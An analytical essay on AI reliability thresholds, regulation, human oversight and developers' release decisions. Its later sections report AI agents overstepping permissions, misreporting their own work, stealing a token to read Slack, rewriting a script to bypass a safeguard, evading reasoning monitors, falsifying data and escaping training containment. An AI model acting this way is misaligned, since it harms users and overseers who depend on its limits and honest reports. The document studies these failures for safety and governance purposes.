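The comparison with people can include costs as well as failures. Let q be the probability that a person fails at a task, p the probability that the model fails, C the cost of a failure, and s the amount saved each time the model does the task. Replacing the person is worthwhile if the model's extra failures cost less than it saves:

(p − q) × C < s

p < q + s / C

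This test compares the chatbot with the person who would otherwise do the work, whereas the B/C test compared it with giving no answer. The figures below are invented and assume that people fail once in 10,000 tasks and that the chatbot saves $10 per task.

| Cost of a failure | s / C | Highest tolerable failure rate for the model |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 99 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
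| $10 million | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |

When a failure would do very serious harm, the model has to be about as reliable as the person it replaces, because the saving from using it is small compared with the harm. It can be about 100 times less reliable than a person when failures do little harm, since the saving matters most then.

The formula assumes that a model's failures do as much harm as a person's, but they may do more. Commenters on Vance's essay noted that people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, and that a person who doesn't understand what is ahead will often slow down. If a model's typical failure does ten times as much harm and using the model saves nothing, its failure rate must be less than a tenth of the person's.

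### Where the formula breaks down

In the last row of the table, the model may fail once more per million tasks than a person. If each failure is a death valued at $10 million, a hospital could accept one extra death for every $10 million it saved. Hospitals can't avoid some trade of this kind, because their budgets are limited and they can spend the savings on other patients. But nobody can compensate the person who died. For harm on the scale of a whole society, an average over many uses may also be meaningless, because the first failure could prevent the later uses that would have made up for it.

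As with the B/C test, one group may get the savings while another bears the risk. A delivery company that replaces its drivers keeps the savings, while pedestrians face any additional danger. A regulator could protect them by leaving out s / C and requiring p to be below q, so that the company's savings can't justify a higher risk to other people.

The formula also leaves out whether failures happen together. Suppose one nurse checks prescriptions at each of 10,000 clinics, and each nurse independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of missing a fatal dose. On average, one clinic a day has a poisoned patient. Now suppose all the clinics instead use the same model, which fails at every clinic on one day in 10,000 and works perfectly on the others. The average is the same, but on the day it fails, 10,000 patients need emergency treatment at once, and many more of them will die than if they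 had arrived one at a time.

The shared model's failures are also harder to detect. At least one nurse would miss a fatal dose on about 63% of days, while a year-long trial of the model would have a 96% chance of showing no failures. A shared model has the advantage that one fix corrects a flaw in every clinic, but the fix would come only after the first day of failures.

The FAA counts any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, and it doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The rule covers the systems of one aeroplane. Extended to the clinics, it would mean treating all copies of the model as one component and never letting that component alone determine whether a patient receives a fatal dose.

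### Medical tests and the FDA

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for a good answer to each, and a language model grades the answers using those criteria. OpenAI also reported a "worst-at-k" score, which is the lowest score among k answers to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. If answers could only pass or fail, this would be the same as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

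The best model in the original tests, o3, averaged 60%, and it scored clearly lower when only the worst of 16 answers counted. Most patients see one answer, which is usually better than the worst of 16, but if 16 patients ask the same question, one of them gets the worst answer. Neither score measures how often the model makes dangerous errors, because an answer can also lose points for leaving out useful details. A hospital would need a separate count of answers that could injure someone.

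A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health compared care with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This supports using the assistant alongside a clinician, but it doesn't give q or p for a model working alone, because the clinicians made the final decisions and could ignore bad advice.

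The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption.

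The FDA has no general maximum failure rate for medical devices. A developer can often get clearance by showing that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Devices with the highest risk need evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The evidence required depends on the device's intended use. This approach works well for software that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, because a trial can count missed cases and false alarms. A chatbot that answers any medical question may have no similar device to be compared with, and no single trial could cover every use.

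### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, judge whether someone should get credit or prioritize emergency calls. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric they used. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups, and must resist attempts to manipulate it. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because someone could ask it about a job application.

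Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on managing risk, requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose, but it doesn't set a number. The developer has to choose a maximum failure rate and defend it. A single figure for all high-risk systems would make little sense, since wrongly rejecting a loan application does less harm than sending an ambulance too late. But two companies with similar products could choose very different thresholds, and regulators or the people who write technical standards would have to decide which is appropriate.

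These duties have also been delayed until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until then, companies can release such systems in the EU without showing that they meet Article 15, although other laws still apply.

### Do autonomous agents need three to five nines?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan believe that agents working autonomously in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, a figure that neither US nor EU law provides. They also believe that agents built on language models are not on track to reach it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which they and two colleagues sent to the US government in March, repeats the claim for critical infrastructure and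 public safety and adds that no current agent comes close.

They present the range as a judgement without deriving it. It matches SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the IEC bands for occasional use, which together cover failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. It also agrees with the B/C test when the harm from a failure is 1,000 to 100,000 times the benefit of one use. The range is therefore reasonable for an agent that makes an important decision a few times a year.

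Five nines (99.999%) can be far too low for an agent that works continuously. An agent with that reliability that completes 1,000 tasks an hour fails about once in 100 hours. If every failure were dangerous, its failure rate would be at least 1,000 times too high for SIL 1, the weakest level for continuous use. If only one failure in 1,000 were dangerous, it would be right at the limit for SIL 1. Judging whether an agent is safe enough to run a power plant therefore requires knowing how many tasks it completes per hour and what share of its failures are dangerous, as well as its success rate.

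The claim that current agents fall far short has better support. On the airline tasks in the Princeton group's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time, so its failure rate was about 200 times too high for three nines. Many of those failures were harmless, so the rate at which it broke rules is more relevant. It broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, which is still 64 times too high, though severe violations were rare. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, which suggests that newer models don't yet reach three nines in difficult situations either. That simulation was designed to provoke misconduct, so its results can't be compared directly with those from customer service.

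The benchmark is also too small to show that an agent has reached the goal. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. Even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three, and the real uncertainty would be greater because repeated runs don't test the agent on new tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in agents' failures to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years.

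In the paper's own data, the failure rate on the airline tasks fell almost by half, from 39.7% with GPT-5.2 to 20.5% with GPT-5.5. If each later step cut failures by the same proportion, it would take about 8 more steps to reach 99.9% reliability and about 15 to reach 99.999%. At one step every six months, that would be about four years and more than seven years, respectively. Two models and 26 tasks are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress could speed up or stall. But this calculation already uses the paper's assumption that each tenfold reduction in failures is equally hard, and it still reaches the goal eventually, so the assumption is better support for saying that models won't get there soon than for saying that they are not on track.

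The researchers also think progress could be faster if developers trained for reliability directly, and they see recent gains in calibration and rule-following as a sign that developers have begun training directly for those two. In the Princeton University response, they ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out reliability requirements for particular settings such as healthcare and finance, similar to safety integrity levels, which depend on the consequences of a failure. For example, a customer service agent that handles payments would have to meet stricter limits than an internal research assistant before a company could move it out of testing.

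## Can checks around the model make up for its failures?

A hospital or an airline needs a low failure rate from the whole system, and the language model is only one part of it. A model that errs too often to act alone may still be good enough if a person or a program stops most of its errors before they take effect, or if someone can reverse them afterwards. The usual measures are human approval, automatic filters, handing the task to a person when the model is unsure, and narrow permissions combined with a way to undo actions. These measures protect against different failures, and all of them make the product slower or less capable.

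### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 uses, and a person reviews every output before it takes effect. The system fails only when the model errs and the reviewer misses the error:

system failure rate = model's error rate × share of those errors that the reviewer misses

If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors lowers the system's failure rate to one in 10,000. If the errors are persuasive and the reviewer misses half of them, the system fails once in 2,000 uses.

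The 90% has to be the reviewer's catch rate for this model's errors. A company that measures it on other errors, such as typing mistakes planted in documents, assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to miss the model's errors than those.

Feedback training gives a reason to doubt that checks can make up for a model's failures. Raters give low scores to the errors they notice, so training tends to remove those errors first. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 1,000 uses, and a reviewer catches the nine obvious ones but misses the subtle one. The reviewer has caught 90% of the errors, and the system fails once in 1,000 uses. Further training then removes the nine obvious errors. The model now errs a tenth as often, but the reviewer misses the one remaining error, so the system still fails once in 1,000 uses.

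### Safeguards that fail together

Adding more safeguards helps less when they tend to fail in the same situations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion uses. If the safeguards always fail in the same situations, the combined failure rate is still 10%, so nine of them add no protection.

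Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. In one condition, a model only pretends to be aligned during training. In another, judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. By their analysis, RLHF is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements are vulnerable to the same five. Combining these three techniques would therefore add little protection against those conditions.

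Other techniques share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering directly changes a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai find only one weakness that clearly affects both: the good behaviour learned in training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Techniques that share a weakness don't always fail together. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other checks on finished models, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently from training. A human reviewer might therefore be a more independent safeguard than another round of training, if the model's answers don't sway the reviewer.

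### How often people catch wrong answers

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported comparing AI output with other online sources. But experiments with deliberately wrong answers suggest that people miss a large share of errors.

In three experiments described in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants logic puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to get some puzzles right and others wrong. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that people in the first experiment solved about 46% of the puzzles without the chatbot. With it, they solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those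 who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. In the third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback led people to reject 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%.

Doctors miss many errors too. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with factual errors or harmful omissions. On average they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. According to a summary by epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

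Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial didn't measure what share of the errors the doctors caught.

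Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

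People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, not much more than the 17% when the AI was right.

The table below applies these results to a model that errs once in 1,000 uses, assuming that reviewers would miss the model's errors as often as people did in the experiments.

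| Reviewers | Errors missed | System failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed careful reviewer | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Experts checking assessments of teaching videos | 56% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| Puzzle solvers with a bonus and feedback | 58% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Doctors checking drafted replies | 67% | about 1 in 1,500 |
| Puzzle solvers without a bonus or feedback | 80% | 1 in 1,250 |

Reviewers at work could do better than this because they are responsible for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's content. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who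 had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

Reviewers could also do worse at work than in experiments, because they see errors less often. In the experiments with doctors in Pakistan, radiologists and teaching experts, about a quarter to a half of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct answers in a row has less reason to stay alert.

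*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of such expectations in a simulation with language models as reviewers. Some were told that 3% of the drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. These reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Reviewers given the true rate always looked something up and let no errors through. By the simulation's accounting, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. Human reviewers may react differently, but the result suggests that making a model more reliable could weaken the review of its output.

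Human review also takes time that the model was supposed to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff. AI drafts often missed clinical context and could sometimes add editing work. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks an hour and each takes one minute to review, the reviews would occupy about 17 people.

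### Automatic filters

An automatic filter, unlike a person, can check every output without getting tired. But it works best on failures its developer can define in advance, such as instructions for self-harm or a payment above a set limit. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is much harder to detect.

A filter's false alarms can outnumber the failures it stops. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 uses, and a filter catches 90% of failures but wrongly blocks 1% of good answers. The filter then blocks about 11 good answers for every failure it stops. False alarms do little harm when the model can try again, as with Redwood's injury filter, but they do more when the filter withholds an answer that somebody urgently needs.

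A filter built on the same language model as the chatbot may fail on the same cases, so a simple calculation can be a more independent check. An airline's service desk, for example, could use ordinary software to check each refund against the booking and the airline's rules before paying it.

Automatic checks can also help human reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped.

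### Handing over when unsure

A model can also decline a request, or pass it to a person, when it is likely to get the answer wrong. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Recent models have improved less at this than at calibration.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in a million cases and hands over the 5% in which it is least confident. If those 50,000 cases include 800 of the errors, the model makes 200 errors in the 950,000 cases it keeps, or one in 4,750. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 50,000 cases include about 50 of the errors, and the failure rate in the rest stays at one in 1,000.

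Even in the better case, people have to handle 49,200 requests that the model would have answered correctly. The model made the 200 remaining errors with some confidence, which may also make them harder for a reviewer to spot.

Poor calibration can also make a confidence threshold harmful. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that automatically blocks a change whenever a coding agent is more than 85% confident that it contains a bug. If the agent's warnings at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the rule blocks dozens of sound changes.

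A request for help must also reach someone who can answer it. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

### Narrow permissions and an undo

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. With read-only access, Replit's coding assistant could not have deleted the company's database. Such a limit works even if nobody recognises an error, so it also protects against persuasive errors and failures that no tester has thought of.

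A confirmation requirement has to be enforced outside the model, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. OpenAI's Operator, for example, made a purchase without the required confirmation. A payment service that rejects every unconfirmed charge would protect the user even when the agent fails to ask.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, since an agent with read-only access to a database can't repair it. They also don't prevent errors in the work the agent is allowed to do. An agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue wrong ones, although a cap on each refund and on the daily total limits the loss.

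Being able to undo an agent's mistakes makes them less costly, but not less frequent. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks, and each lost file costs $10,000. The average loss is $10 per task. If a backup can restore 99% of these files for $20 each, the average loss falls to about 12 cents. The agent could then make this mistake about 80 times as often before the average loss returned to $10.

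But nobody can take back a leaked medical record, or bad advice that someone has already acted on. An undo also works only if somebody notices the failure while the backup still exists. Rabanser and colleagues add that changes are harder to roll back when an agent varies the order of its actions between runs, even when the final result is correct.

### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. When a coding assistant suggests a change, a programmer reviews it before it takes effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is annoying but not dangerous. They believe this review is why coding assistants became widely used despite being imperfectly reliable. When an agent works unattended, no one checks for errors before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore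 be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its tasks, so without supervision it would get 100 of every 1,000 wrong. A person needs 30 minutes to do each task and 5 minutes to check the agent's work. If the person finds every failure and redoes those tasks, the average time per task is 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes, which saves 22 minutes. If checking took 28 minutes, the average would be 31 minutes, and the person would be better off working alone. A 90% success rate is therefore useful only when checking is much faster than doing the work.

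The argument also depends on the reviewer catching the errors. Programmers can often catch faulty code by running it, but the doctors who reviewed drafted replies had no such test. If reviewers missed two-thirds of the errors made by an agent with a 90% success rate, about 67 of every 1,000 tasks would still go wrong, so human review alone would not make the agent safe for important work.

Before relying on reviewers, a company can plant known errors among the outputs they check and measure how many they catch. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so the company also needs to look for real errors the reviewers missed.

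One agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. An airline might let its agent change seats without approval, because a customer can usually change back, but require a person to approve canceling a ticket that the airline can't reissue at the same price.

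## How do developers decide that a model behaves well enough to release?

Before a release, developers run many behaviour tests on a model, compare the results with those of earlier models, and leave the decision to senior staff. They publish many of the results, but usually don't say what result would have stopped the release. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a rare public example of a model that failed.

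### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, the company said it had dropped the plan. According to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, the new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests.

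Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The first was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, meaning whether a model keeps to what the user has permitted and asks before going further. The model sometimes went ahead without asking, and tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The second was honesty about its own work, since it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done.

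An agent that oversteps its permissions and leaves this out of its reports is worse than one with either fault alone. Suppose an agent oversteps in one task in 100. If it always reports this, the user can try to repair the damage. If it reports only half of these oversteps, one task in 200 contains a problem the user has no reason to look for.

The model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", which NDTV Profit describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. She said OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within its limits against having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. For example, an agent that can't find a file should look elsewhere if somebody has moved the file, but should stop and ask if somebody has denied it access. Suppose 100 obstacles include 90 ordinary faults and 10 deliberate restrictions. An agent that always presses on may finish 90 more tasks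 than one that always stops, but it will overstep 10 times. To finish those tasks without overstepping, an agent has to learn to tell a fault from a restriction. Models can improve in both respects, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to overstep in its tests.

OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model, according to the Journal's article, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The blogger praised OpenAI for announcing the decision openly. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, played it down on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. The press accounts don't give the model's scores or the scores it needed.

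### What GPT-6 Astra's results looked like

GPT-6 Astra passed, and its results give some idea of what OpenAI accepts. The figures below come from the system card OpenAI published with the model. Apollo Research ran the last test, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
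| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction in simulated office work | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Drew a flag for serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

In the office-work tests, both models had the default instructions, which say when to ask for approval. OpenAI made these tests adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so 4.3% is not the rate of unauthorised transactions in ordinary use.

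The replayed coding tasks come closer to ordinary use. OpenAI used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, and a monitoring model graded each model's next turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at that level, or about one in 1,600 turns. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

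Because there were only 34 flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,100 to one in 2,300. The rate per task may be higher because a long task contains many turns.

The drop from Sol to Astra may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol does, so part of the drop could be misconduct that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

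### Better than the last model

The card's alignment chapter doesn't give the rate Astra had to reach in any of these tests, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary released with the model. Both mainly compare Astra with Sol. OpenAI does have thresholds for capability. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity because it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. At that level, the company must add stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't limit how often the model may misbehave.

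Comparing a new model with the previous one is easy and catches regressions, but the result depends on which model came before. A new model that caused unintended outcomes in 5% of the office tests would look like clear progress next to Sol's 8.0% and a clear step back next to Astra's 3.0%. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, but it may still have behaved better than Sol, which people were already using.

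A relative standard can also slip gradually. If a company allowed each new model to fail 10% more often than the one before, the failure rate would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

OpenAI's next release shows why the missing number matters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. It released a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same time. According to their system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was investigating why.

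This fault resembles one of the two that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. It may be rarer, or it may be milder, since leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misstating an action. Without GPT-6.1's scores and a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.

The same uncertainty affects monitoring. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", unless it found new ways to show that their good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no value for the limit. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. Its alignment scores were similar to its predecessor's, but it showed more signs of recognising tests, so thezvi reads the scores as a sign that alignment got worse.

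### Anthropic's verdicts in words

Anthropic also compares its models with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company had rated another model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the danger of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". Different readers might take this phrase to mean one in 1,000 or one in a million.

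Anthropic has also published very low rates of misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.063%, because the two companies define and count misconduct differently. The rates also depend on the situation. When testers wrote the start of the model's response for it, Mythos Preview went on to take destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time.

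Anthropic advised the first users of Mythos Preview not to run it unmonitored where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. By this advice, the standard depends on how much harm the model could do in a given use, so the same model can be good enough for some uses and not for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company also released one model in two forms in September 2026. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

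### Safety cases

A system card reports many results and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, whereas a safety case has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

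Suppose a company wants to show that an agent will permanently destroy data in fewer than one in a million tasks. Its argument might have the following three parts, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts a forbidden deletion in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 realistic tasks without an attempt |
| The permission system lets through at most 1 in 100 attempts | 300 attempts by testers, all blocked |
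| Backups fail to restore at most 1 in 100 deletions | 300 deletions, all restored |

If the three kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is at most one in ten million. The company needs 3,600 trials to support this, while testing the whole system directly for that rate would take 30 million. Each of the three bounds uses the rule of three and so has 95% confidence, which means all three hold with at least 85% confidence.

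Writing the argument down also exposes its weak points. An agent that edits the permission system before deleting anything would defeat two of the protections at once. This concern is realistic because, in one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra rewrote a deployment script to get past a safeguard. A critic could also ask whether the agent recognised the 3,000 tasks as a test. The conclusion holds only for the stated use, so the company would need a new argument if it gave the agent access to another system.

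On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI proposed applying this idea before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

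*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 (in Chinese), describes the procedure in OpenAI's guidelines. The team in charge of a run writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

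The dissent report and the vetoes make it harder for one optimistic team to get a run approved. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI, and two of them could read the same case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A target such as the one-in-a-million figure above would give them something to check the case against.

### Models that only the developer uses

Jain also said that OpenAI has an extremely high bar for safety and alignment when it ships a model to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It makes sense to hold a released model to a stricter standard than an internal one, because far more people use it, the developer can't choose what they ask for, and many don't know its weaknesses. Employees can watch an unreleased model more closely and switch it off.

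But several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in training or testing.

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- Also in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.
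- An experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database.
- On 20 September, an agent in training that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The affected organisations had not chosen to use these models, so warnings to users could not have protected them. In August, OpenAI had also described a rule that should have limited such delays. Under this rule, the company halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the rule already covered the run of 20 September, it didn't work as described.

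Internal use can therefore cause more harm than customer use even when it produces far fewer failures. Suppose customers run 100 million tasks a week, and one in 100,000 fails at a cost of $100. Those 1,000 failures cost $100,000 a week. If the developer runs only 10,000 training tasks in the same week, but one of them breaks into another company's systems at a cost of $1 million, the loss from training is ten times as large.

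OpenAI has changed its practice since July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break out.

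A lower standard for behaviour inside the company can be reasonable, but it makes containment more important. If an unfinished model tries to leave its permitted environment once in 100 tasks and a finished one tries once in 100,000, the barriers around the unfinished model must be 1,000 times less likely to fail to keep the overall risk the same. The summer's incidents showed that OpenAI's barriers were not that strong.

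Public rules cover internal deployment less than external deployment. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

### Who should set the bar?

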